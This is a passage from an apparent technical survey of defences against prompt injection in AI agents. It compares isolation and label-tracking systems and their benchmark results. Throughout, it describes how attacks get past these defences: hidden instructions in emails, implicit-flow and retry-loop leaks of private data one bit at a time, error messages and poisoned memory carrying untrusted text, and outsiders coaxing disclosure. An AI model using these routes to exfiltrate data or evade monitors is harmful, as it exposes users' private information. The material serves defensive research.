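In the basic design, the integrity rule blocked this message because the planner had read the supplier's email. Here the planner hasn't read it, so its decision to message the manager is still trusted, even though the message's text isn't.

### Which rule to apply before sending

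*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrity rule "trusted action" and the confidentiality rule "permitted flow". The trusted-action policy can cover only the planner's decision to make the call, or also some or all of the arguments. A developer can require a specific one of these policies, accept either, or require both, and this choice determines whether the labels protect the account number.

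The table applies four possible rules to the email tool. The trusted-action policy here checks only the planner's decision, not the labels on the arguments.

| Rule | Summary to the manager | Draft to the supplier, based on the whole customer record |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permitted flow | Allowed | Blocked |
| Either policy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both policies | Allowed | Blocked |

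When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, they used the "either" rule for sending emails and chat messages, which would let the draft with the disguised account number go out. They reason that a release of private data in a trusted conversation is probably intentional. That makes sense if the user has said "send the supplier the account number", but less sense if a model wrote the draft after reading a stranger's instructions.

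They used the trusted-action policy alone for 21 of 27 tools, including the one that transfers money, and didn't check the labels on the arguments. A plan to pay an invoice would therefore pass even if the quarantined model had taken the account from a forged invoice. FIDES can block both the draft to the supplier and the payment to the forged account, but it needs a separate rule for each. The first would require a permitted flow for every email, and the second would require the payee's account to be trusted. The second resembles a rule that Costa and colleagues describe for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body. A company that installs such a system gets data-flow security only if it writes rules that check the arguments.

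The strictest trusted-action policy requires every argument to be trusted, so it would block the manager's summary, even an accurate one, because the text came from the supplier. It would also stop an attack that neither isolation nor reader labels can prevent, in which the hidden line makes the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, so developers can now use this design in ordinary software. FIDES tracks the labels automatically through tool calls.

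### Letting the planner learn a little

A planner given only variable names can't handle a request such as "If there is a meeting request in my last three emails, add it to my calendar", because the next step depends on what the emails contain. CaMeL can write the condition into its program in advance, but its planner can't add steps based on the result. In FIDES, the planner can read a variable's contents. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and an untrusted label blocks later calls that require a trusted conversation.

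To avoid this, Costa and colleagues restrict the form of the answer. The planner calls the quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a meeting request and accepts only yes or no. The software that generates the model's output enforces this format, so the model can't return anything else. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, calls the quarantined model again to extract the details into another variable. The planner then passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

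FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight tasks at most three. A policy can let the planner act on a yes/no answer from an untrusted email while refusing free text from the same email. One bit is too little to contain an instruction, but the attacker can still choose its value and so decide whether the assistant creates the meeting. The attacker can also write the meeting details freely, because the limit doesn't cover them. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them, so those tests don't measure how well they work.

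Another option is to ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies and can plan around them. Before the planner opens a variable, it must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

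Endorsement relies heavily on the user's judgement. The line in the supplier's email is invisible to a human reader, so a user who endorsed that email would mark the attacker's instruction as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues were more cautious about declassification, which loosens the limits on who may read private data. They left it out of Prudentia because whether to release something depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer that the user approve each call.

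Labels can also relax the ban on tools for the model that reads untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* proposes a design in which a second agent can read the supplier's email and still call some tools, because the label it picks up from the email determines which calls it can still make. It returns its answer with a label attached, and the main agent's label doesn't change.

### Why rewording doesn't remove the label

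A value-matching filter has to work out from an outgoing text whether it contains private data. A labelling system computes the answer from the inputs instead. If a model M produces a text from the values x₁, …, xₙ, then

label(M(x₁, …, xₙ)) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

The text M wrote doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A quarantined model can translate the customer's record, encode it in Base64, swap its digits or turn it into a poem, and the result will have the same permitted readers as the record. If the model splits the account number into four variables, each piece gets the full label. Repeated paraphrasing lowered the similarity scores that NeuroTaint relied on, but a label after ten rewritings is at least as strict as after one.

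The same applies to integrity. Girrens and Wang point out that a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted, so an attacker can't use the quarantined model to turn untrusted text into something a sensitive tool will accept. This also rules out the semantic laundering that Wu and Gong describe.

This argument covers explicit flows but not implicit ones, in which the choice of action reveals information. It also requires that the data had the right label when it entered the system and that the program has tracked every step since.

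The first assumption is hard to satisfy because most company data has no labels. Costa and colleagues had to add labels to AgentDojo themselves. They inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely. A label that allows too many readers is more dangerous than one that allows too few. If the database tool labels the customer's record "anyone", every later check will allow the account number to be sent to anyone.

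A label also applies to a particular copy of a fact. Suppose an employee pasted the account number into a page that all staff can read. An agent that finds the number there will treat it as readable by all staff, whatever label it has in the customer database.

Tools need labels of their own, since their inputs don't always show how sensitive their results are. A customer's name may be public, but a search for that name returns a private record. SPA therefore gives each tool a baseline label and joins it to the labels of the inputs:

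label(result) = label(inputs) ⊔ baseline(tool).

Tracking fails most easily when data leaves the program and comes back. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the agent saved only the text, Tuesday's planner might treat the attacker's instruction as part of its own notes, or pay the attacker's account without any sign that the account number came from outside. SPA stores each value with its label and a short description that the planner wrote before it had any contact with the data. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description, and the program retrieves the value and restores its original label while the plan is running.

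Data can lose its label if the planner sees it. SPA gives any text that the planner writes directly into a plan the same label as the user's request. In the running example, the account number is already in the conversation when the user makes the request. If the planner could see the number, it could type the digits into an email, and they would have the request's label instead of the customer database's. SPA prevents this by hiding stored values from the planner.

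FIDES can either hide the record in a variable or add the record's label to the whole conversation. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues hid values only when they were untrusted, so a private but trusted record would have stayed visible. Only the user and the manager could read anything the planner wrote afterwards. Under a strict permitted-flow rule, the assistant couldn't write even a thank-you note to the supplier until it started a new conversation.

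## What can still leak when the planner is isolated

A label stays with the account number through any rewording, but it doesn't automatically carry over to choices the agent makes based on that number. If an assistant accepts an outsider's meeting invitation only when the last digit is even, its reply reveals whether the digit is even. The protection depends on which information flows the system's guarantee covers and on whether the software works as designed.

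### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking enforces a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the company's data that differ only in private entries, so that they look the same to an outside observer. Write this as d₁ ≈ d₂. Take any sequence of tool calls that the agent could make starting from d₁, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

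if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

In other words, if someone replayed exactly the same calls on different private data, the observer would see no difference.

Noninterference is stronger because it requires the observer to see the same thing even when the agent starts again from d₂ and chooses its own calls. In the meeting invitation example, suppose the account number ends in 4 in d₁ and in 5 in d₂. Replaying "accept the invitation" on d₂ sends the outsider the same acceptance, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. But when the agent starts from d₂, it declines, so it violates noninterference.

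Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy because noninterference would make most agents useless. Noninterference would essentially ban any call that writes to a public place after a call that might have read private data. Once the assistant had opened the customer's record, it couldn't answer an outsider's invitation at all. TaintDroid, which tracks data on Android phones, makes the same compromise, as do web browsers. Dongol adds that noninterference forbids even disclosures the user wants, such as sending a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting.

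FIDES may still block the reply to the outsider. If its planner has read the digit, the conversation takes on the record's label, and a rule that checks permitted readers would stop the reply. But a rule that checks only whether the action is trusted would allow it, because the company's own record is trusted. Most tools in the AgentDojo tests had only this trust rule. A policy that exempts yes/no answers from the reader check would also let the reply through.

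### How much a choice can reveal

A ten-digit number holds log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits, so leaking it at one bit per run takes at least 34 runs. An unrestricted string can carry the whole number in one run. The table applies when the attacker sees one outcome per run.

| What the attacker sees in each run | Bits per run, at most | Runs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One of two actions | 1 | 34 |
| One of eight actions | 3 | 12 |
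| A 100-character text drawn from 64 symbols | 600 | 1 |

The text in the last row could hold 18 account numbers. Restricting what the attacker can see therefore greatly slows a leak, even when it can't prevent one.

These are minimum figures, since a model will sometimes answer wrongly and the attacker may have to repeat a question. But the runs can accumulate quickly. If an assistant answers every meeting request automatically, the attacker can trigger a run by sending an email. If the user asks the assistant to answer all the requests in the inbox, one run may contain dozens of choices. A single choice can also be enough to reveal a one-bit secret, such as whether a patient is HIV-positive.

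An attacker who can't influence the planner has to find a plan that already contains a suitable choice. Suppose the user asks the assistant to accept the supplier's delivery slot if it suits the customer and decline it otherwise. The quarantined model reads the supplier's email and the customer's record and answers yes or no. The hidden line in the email can make that answer depend on the account number instead of the delivery slot. The plan then runs exactly as written, and the reply accepting or declining the slot gives the supplier one bit of the number.

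### Proofs about three dual-model agents

Dongol analysed this kind of leak with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The analysis compares the real agent with the imaginary one that never obeys untrusted text, with both running under the same monitor. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker content but different private data, in which the attacker sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if the imaginary agent can also reveal every such difference, perhaps in response to a different message from the attacker.

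Dongol applied this test to three agents with a planner and a quarantined model. Each agent reads the user's private notes and the attacker's email, and asks the quarantined model for an answer based on both.

| Agent | What it does with the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | Sends the answer to the attacker | Leaks, because the answer can quote the notes |
| Tags on data | Tries to send the answer, but the monitor refuses because the notes are private | Secure if refused requests stay hidden |
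| Tags on data, with a branch | Sends 1 or 0, depending on the answer | Leaks, because both numbers are public and pass the check |

The agent with no tags leaks even though its planner never sees the email, so isolation alone doesn't protect the notes. The tagged agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the monitor refuses to send anything, even an honest answer. If the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, perhaps in a public log, the tagged agent leaks too. Seeing only which tool the monitor refused would be harmless here.

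Adding the branch removes the protection. An attacker can make the injected answer 1 exactly when the notes have a certain value, then learn from the number that arrives whether they do. The imaginary agent's answer depends only on the email, so it never reveals whether the notes have that value. Each verdict applies to one small plan, but one counterexample is enough to prove that labelling data doesn't secure every plan.

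### Labelling the conditions as well

CaMeL's strict mode is meant to address this problem by also giving each value the labels of the conditions that control it. In the branching agent, the 1 and the 0 would inherit the label of the notes, and the monitor would refuse to send either. Dongol's tags represent only CaMeL's normal mode, so the proofs don't establish that strict mode works.

Strict mode blocks more legitimate work because a step inherits the condition's label even when the choice is harmless. The supplier couldn't receive an honest answer about the delivery slot, because that answer depends on the customer's record. Integrity labels cause a similar problem. If a plan loops over untrusted emails, everything inside the loop counts as influenced by them.

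Labelling the conditions can also miss a branch that the program doesn't take. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, illustrate this with an example that goes back to the 1970s. A program has two public flags, A and B, both set to true. It then does the following:

1. If the customer's balance is high, set A to false.
2. If A is still true, set B to false.
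3. If B is still true, send an email to the outsider.

| | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| A after step 1 | False, labelled secret | True, public |
| B after step 2 | True, public | False, public |
| Email to the outsider | Sent | Not sent |

When the balance is high, the program skips the change to B and so never labels B as secret, even though B's value depends on the balance. The program then sends the email under a condition labeled public, so the check allows it. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL blocks an email sent directly inside a branch on the balance but misses this version, because it raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs.

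Garby and colleagues found another gap in how CaMeL retries a failed plan. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but the Python loop around it doesn't. Suppose a plan makes a call that the policy blocks only when some private fact is true. The refusal reveals the fact, and the next attempt starts without a label to record this. Each attempt can test a new fact and leak one more bit, so a loop that allowed 34 attempts could reveal the whole account number within one user request.

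Nothing would lead an isolated planner to write such contrived plans. But they matter if untrusted text reaches the planner, because the label checks are then the main remaining defence.

### The LLMbda remedy

Garby and colleagues address these gaps with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels every value as well as the conversation with the model. If a program branches on a secret and then tries to add to a public conversation, the interpreter halts it. The same rule would halt the two-flag example at step 1, where a secret condition would change the public flag A.

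To avoid leaks through retries, the Randori agent first tests its plan on invented data. The planner can repair the plan as often as necessary there, since the errors can't contain real secrets or untrusted text. Once the plan works, the agent runs it on the real data without further repairs. The whole loop runs inside LLMbda, so LLMbda's labels also cover the retries.

Garby and colleagues then prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They had to define it in terms of probabilities because a language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas Costa and colleagues assume a model that always gives the same one. Let D be the statistical distance between what an observer sees in two runs with different secrets, where 0 means that the outputs have identical probabilities. If the runs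 fail to finish with probabilities h₁ and h₂, then

D ≤ (h₁ + h₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, D is 0. If each has a 1% chance of halting, D is at most 0.01. The theorem doesn't rule out someone learning a secret by noticing that a run has halted. For instance, anyone who notices that the program with the two flags has halted learns that the balance is high.

The language also lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted, since some tasks can't work otherwise. A second theorem guarantees that these exceptions can't weaken the protection of secrets, but they can let an attacker influence an action. In 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

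The guarantee also depends on the developer labelling every source correctly and putting the right checks on every sensitive tool. LLMbda treats all data sources as part of the program, so the proof doesn't fully model an agent's exchanges with outside services.

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, handles conditions by checking the plan before it runs. Every step inside a branch inherits the condition's label, and SPA checks both branches because either could run. A variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends, so it can't carry a fact out as the public flag B did. A refusal reveals nothing about the account number because it depends only on the plan and the labels. A tool error during the run could still leak information about private values if it happened only for certain values and the attacker noticed that the request had ended.

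### Withdrawing tools before the first untrusted read

An agent can avoid much of this complexity by giving up the tools that could leak data. Dongol proves that a plan is relatively secure if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The monitor then refuses every injected call, and these refusals have no effect that the attacker can see. Everything else happens as it would with the imaginary agent.

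The agent has to give up its sending tool before it reads the email. If it keeps the tool until it has read both the email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. Giving up the tool after the email but before the secret is also too late, because the agent may already hold private data from earlier work. In the running example, the account number is in the conversation before the assistant opens the supplier's email.

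The theorem holds for every plan, but it makes several assumptions about the model and the software:

- Each injection produces a single call. A longer injected program could overwrite a value that the plan later sends, and the secret would then leave in a planned call. Dongol extends the theorem to longer programs if the system discards their changes and the monitor also blocks their attempts to read more data.
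- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem excludes a model that looks at a secret, or at the monitor's response, before deciding when to obey.
- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and every call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't see refusals or the agent's internal steps, and can't write to any source that the system trusts.

The basic result also ignores timing. This matters when the user approves the exact text of a reply and an injection tries to send a private value. The monitor allows the injected call only if the value equals the reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, but the agent sends it one step earlier when the two match. An attacker who can time the agent's steps therefore learns whether the private value equals the reply.

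Dongol leaves out attacks that cause harm without leaking data, groups of agents, and mistakes by the planner. The proofs also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. They don't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in the basic loop, because those agents have no fixed plan for the imaginary agent to follow.

Relative security can also accept a large leak if the plan permits a small one. Suppose an agent is designed to tell a stranger whether a guessed account number is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole number. With the right guess, a stranger could use the imaginary agent's answer to tell any two account numbers apart, so the real agent counts as relatively secure. But a wrong guess rules out only one of ten billion possible numbers, while the injected message reveals all ten digits. Dongol defines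 a stricter version that rejects this agent, and the theorem about withdrawing tools also holds under that version.

### Untrusted text in error messages

All these designs depend on keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but ordinary software can accidentally break that separation. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, found that an error message can carry untrusted text back to a planner that is trying to repair its plan. If the system labels whatever the planner writes as trusted, an address that the planner copies from the error message looks as if it came from the user.

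CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this risk, but Garby and colleagues point out that the censorship has no formal guarantee. SPA avoids the problem by ending the request when anything fails, so a trivial formatting error can stop a legitimate task. Randori's practice runs on invented data allow repairs without exposing the planner to real data, but they may not reproduce every problem that real data causes.

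A compromise would be to give the planner an error code from a fixed list. With 16 possible codes, each failure could carry at most four bits, too little for an instruction. But repeated failures could reveal private data a little at a time, so the system would also have to limit the number of attempts.

Small mistakes in label tracking can have similar effects. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a plan had inserted it into a longer string. Even if the design is sound, software with such a mistake may not provide the intended protection.

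### Labels lost between sessions

Long-term memory gives untrusted text another way to reach the planner. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page made the assistant store an instruction in its memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, even though starting a new conversation clears the old text. If the system treats its own memory as trusted, the planner reads the instruction while it can still use its tools. In the model, the system closes this gap by treating the memory as untrusted and withdrawing the tools whenever the agent loads it.

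SPA closes this route by showing the planner only a description of each stored value, including its expected format and the request that produced it. When a plan retrieves the value, the value regains its original label.

Girrens and Wang tested this on AgentDojo-MQ, a version of AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. With label checks on, their attack succeeded 0.2% of the time. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks. The planner could therefore still find most of what it needed with the values hidden, but the checks caused many tasks to fail.

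SPA restores labels only for values in its own store. If the agent writes the account number to an outside file and later reads it back, the number's new label depends on how the developer labelled the file-reading tool and its inputs. If the new label is too permissive, the original restriction on who may read the number is lost.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to preserve the history of memories that a model has rewritten. In the hardest case they consider, an attacker plants text on a web page, the model summarises it, and the agent saves the summary as its own note. A digital signature proves that the agent wrote the note but not where the ideas came from. MemLineage therefore records which earlier entries the model had read when it wrote each note, and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one. Each entry also has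 a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new entry c takes the highest risk level among the parents p whose influence exceeds a threshold τ:

risk(c) = max { risk(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

If every link in a chain exceeds the threshold, MemLineage can still trace the note to an untrusted origin, however many times the model rewrites the text. It can then refuse a payment or other sensitive action that relies on the note.

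The guarantee fails if the program underestimates a link's weight. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 70% of the one before, so the fourth is 0.31 and the fifth is 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted by default, so an attacker who can lower the weights can remove the label. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk and note that a company can reverse the default, though this causes more false alarms. A company can also give every entry the model read a weight of 1, which works like ordinary label tracking and marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

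In scripted tests of three kinds of memory attack, MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped only one. In a separate test with six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, run on a deliberately vulnerable setup, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. These small tests confirm that MemLineage works when it records the influences correctly, but they give little evidence of how often it would record them correctly in a real agent's memory.

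MemLineage protects only integrity. It can stop an untrusted note from justifying a payment, but Ouyang and Hou treat leaks of private memories as out of scope. To keep a stored account number secret, the system would also have to save a label listing who may read it and check that label whenever the agent used the number again.

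## What tests show about protection and lost usefulness

A check that blocks unsafe calls also blocks some that the user wanted. Costa and colleagues measured both effects for FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, and most later studies start from the gap they found between protected and unprotected agents.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues used all 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. They ran each user task against every injection task from the same suite and averaged the results over five runs. Every attack followed one fixed template, designed for an attacker who knows the agent's tools. The agents ran on GPT-4o. When a call broke a rule, the program blocked it and notified the planner, which could then try something else.

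| Design | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text therefore stopped most of the attacks before any rule applied. The other 21 succeeded because FIDES lets its planner open a variable and read the contents, and without checks nothing limits what the planner does next. A simpler planner that could not open variables resisted every attack even without checks, but it completed far fewer tasks.

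The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, and Costa and colleagues rejected all three. Across the designs they tested, they rejected some cases because AgentDojo had counted a call that the program blocked, and others because the rules allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. They also rejected attacks that changed only the text of the reply, for instance by making the assistant praise a particular place. Such attacks could still mislead a user, so the zeros mean only that no attack broke the rules.

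The price was a large drop in utility, measured here without attacks.

| Suite | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These GPT-4o figures are dated, and OpenAI's stronger o1 model improved on them in the same study. FIDES with checks completed 64.5% of the office tasks, 68.0% of travel, 56.2% of banking and 54.3% of Slack using o1. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES beat a basic planner under the same checks by 16 percentage points with o1 and by 8 with GPT-4o. FIDES was still well behind a basic planner without checks.

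Averaging the four suites equally separates two causes of the loss.

| Design | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With GPT-4o, most of the lost usefulness came from the model mixing up variable names and often failing to use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, the loss from these errors fell from about 24 points to 6, but the loss from the checks themselves rose from 11 points to about 17. A better model doesn't remove this second loss because it still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

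### Three types of task

How much the rules forbid depends on how much the planner has to read. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three types.

- **A fixed plan.** "Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack" needs the same two calls whatever the emails contain. The planner passes them along as a variable without reading them.
- **A fixed plan with text extraction.** "Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague" also has a fixed order of calls, but some model has to read the emails. The quarantined model can do this.
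- **A plan that depends on what the agent reads.** "Follow the instructions in this file" might require a payment, a change of address or nothing at all. The planner can't choose a tool until it knows what the file says, and once it has read the file, the rules block most banking tools.

The mix varies greatly between suites, and it explains much of the pattern in the results.

| Suite | Fixed plan | Fixed plan with extraction | Plan depends on data | FIDES with o1 and checks |
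|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 54.3% |

Under these rules, FIDES can in principle complete every task that has a fixed plan. Such tasks make up 56% of the banking suite and 57% of the Slack suite, almost exactly the shares that FIDES completed with o1. A stronger model would therefore help little in those two suites unless the rules or the design change. It could help much more in the office work and travel suites, where at least 90% of the tasks have a fixed plan.

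The match isn't perfect, because an agent sometimes completes a task it shouldn't be able to. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions. It flagged a large payment as suspicious based on the amount alone and changed the password, which AgentDojo scored as a success.

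### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison with an unprotected agent because, they argue, such an agent doesn't act freely in practice. GitHub's Copilot assistant in the code editor Visual Studio Code, for example, can read files by itself but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. Letting the basic planner act without asking in a benchmark therefore amounts to assuming that a person approves everything.

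In February 2026 they therefore proposed measuring how much an agent can do alone by the share of tasks it completes without approval and the total number of approvals it needs across the tasks it completes. They tested four agents on AgentDojo, including Prudentia, the version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and rules. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential call, while the other three needed it only for calls that broke a rule. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini.

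| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they show which calls don't need human approval. Giving the planner the rules also helps it avoid opening variables needlessly. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

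Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. With all four models, it needed no approvals and let no attacks through, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, both of which have fixed plans. The result confirms that isolation suits such tasks but leaves the harder type untested.

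### Agents that use a screen

AgentDojo's tools have clear names and return tidy data, which makes planning ahead unusually easy. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues applied the same isolation to agents that look at a screen and click. These agents need plans averaging 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for AgentDojo.

The tests used OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The isolated agent reportedly kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 62 of 109 tasks when it could try five separate plans and count the best. With one plan, it completed 31, or 28.4%. The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience, because someone has to know which of the five plans will work, and a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

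The reported gain for a small open model calls for similar care. The isolated agent scored 29.0% on the whole benchmark, against 24.4% without isolation, but the higher score again counts the best of three plans. With one plan, the isolated agent would have scored about 22%.

The planner's design also affects how many tokens the agent uses. When the planner wrote its whole plan at the start, as in CaMeL, the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Choosing one step at a time, as in FIDES, raised that to 29.6 times as many, because the program sent the model the full history at every step.

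Isolation prevented injected instructions from adding steps to the plan, but a false image could still affect which of the existing steps ran. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advert as a cookie notice and led the agent to a website the attacker chose. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent this. Rules like those for email are also hard to write for clicks, since "click at this point" may close a notice or make a payment.

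### Letting the agent read and still act

The Slack suite is hard for designs that fix the plan in advance because the right action in many of its tasks depends on the content of a message or web page. *Language-Based Agent Control* (May 2026) uses the suite to compare CaMeL with another system, ELBA. An ELBA agent writes short Haskell programs, and an automatic check rejects any program that could take a forbidden kind of action. A second agent, which keeps the tools its labels allow, can then read the data and write the next program.

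The table shows how many of the suite's 21 tasks each system completed without attacks.

| Model | ELBA, with data rules | CaMeL, with data rules | ELBA, without | CaMeL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With the rules on, ELBA completed more of the 21 tasks than CaMeL with all four models. The sample is small, but ELBA also led in larger tests under attack. ELBA enforces its own style of rule, so its lead may come partly from the rules and partly from the design. It also took about three times as long to run. Turning on the rules stopped ELBA from completing 6 to 8 of the 14 to 18 tasks it could otherwise complete, even though the models were far stronger than GPT-4o.

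Both systems had resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks even without data rules, so the researchers built a harsher test. They altered ELBA so that any second agent that read an injected instruction received it as its own task, which meant the model could not ignore the attack. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks then succeeded without rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is better evidence than the standard test because the protection no longer depends on the model ignoring injected instructions, though the attacker's goals still came from AgentDojo.

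Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, consider what an agent should do after a refusal. Otherwise, one look at an untrusted page can leave the agent unable to finish. APPA, published in July, gives the agent a list of permitted ways forward:

- complete a missing earlier step, such as obtaining a manager's sign-off;
- get approval for this exact call and no other;
- run the data through a trusted program that removes the sensitive part;
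- create a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted text.

The temporary copy must answer in a fixed form, much like the restricted answers in FIDES, and the program then discards the copy and everything it read. A malicious page can still make these answers false, so a company has to decide whether to trust them.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on 20 office scenarios they had designed themselves. It completed 88% to 90% of 200 attempts with each model, and no attack succeeded. Half of the attempts used a prompt that encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions. With one of the models, removing the list of ways forward reduced the completion rate from 88% to 35%, and removing temporary copies instead reduced it to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases. Earlier designs therefore lost some usefulness unnecessarily, at least in tasks where the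 company had registered a legitimate way forward.

Kravchenko and colleagues' comparison with FIDES is less informative because they wrote the FIDES configurations themselves, and they acknowledge that the rules left out requirements the scenarios test, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. The two configurations completed 36% to 46% of the same office tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. On a public benchmark of 24 tasks, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, one FIDES configuration completed 72.5% of tasks and APPA completed 64.2%.

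### When an outsider simply asks

An attacker may not need an injection to get private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) studied agents that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. The outsider could send requests but couldn't inject commands or tamper with the tools.

The new attacks take three forms. One presents disclosure as ordinary teamwork on a shared document. Another splits the request and the answer between two channels so that the agent doesn't connect them. In the third, called an implicit flow, the outsider mixes true and false records and learns which are true from the ones the agent leaves in place. When the agent had detailed written instructions on consent, these attacks extracted 44% to 76% of the sensitive items, compared with 2% to 3% for earlier attacks.

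The FlowSeal defence labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the agent has read private records and the recipient isn't on an approved list, a separate model compares those records with the proposed output and marks it "safe" or "blocked". That model doesn't receive the outsider's messages. FlowSeal kept leaks between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best rival's 75.9%. On an agent connected to real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate through selective deletion was 0% with FlowSeal, compared with 34.7% with another defence.

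FlowSeal's small loss of utility is encouraging, but it depends on a compromise. Under a strict label rule, the assistant couldn't send an outsider anything after reading a private record. FlowSeal allows harmless messages by having a language model judge their meaning, and its proof of confidentiality holds only if that model makes no mistakes. A customer's account number in a private digit code would be hard for the model to judge correctly. The tests compared FlowSeal only with defences built from written prompts. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, which they describe as leaving enforcement to the language model, whereas Costa and colleagues describe an ordinary program checking each call.

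### Several agents working together

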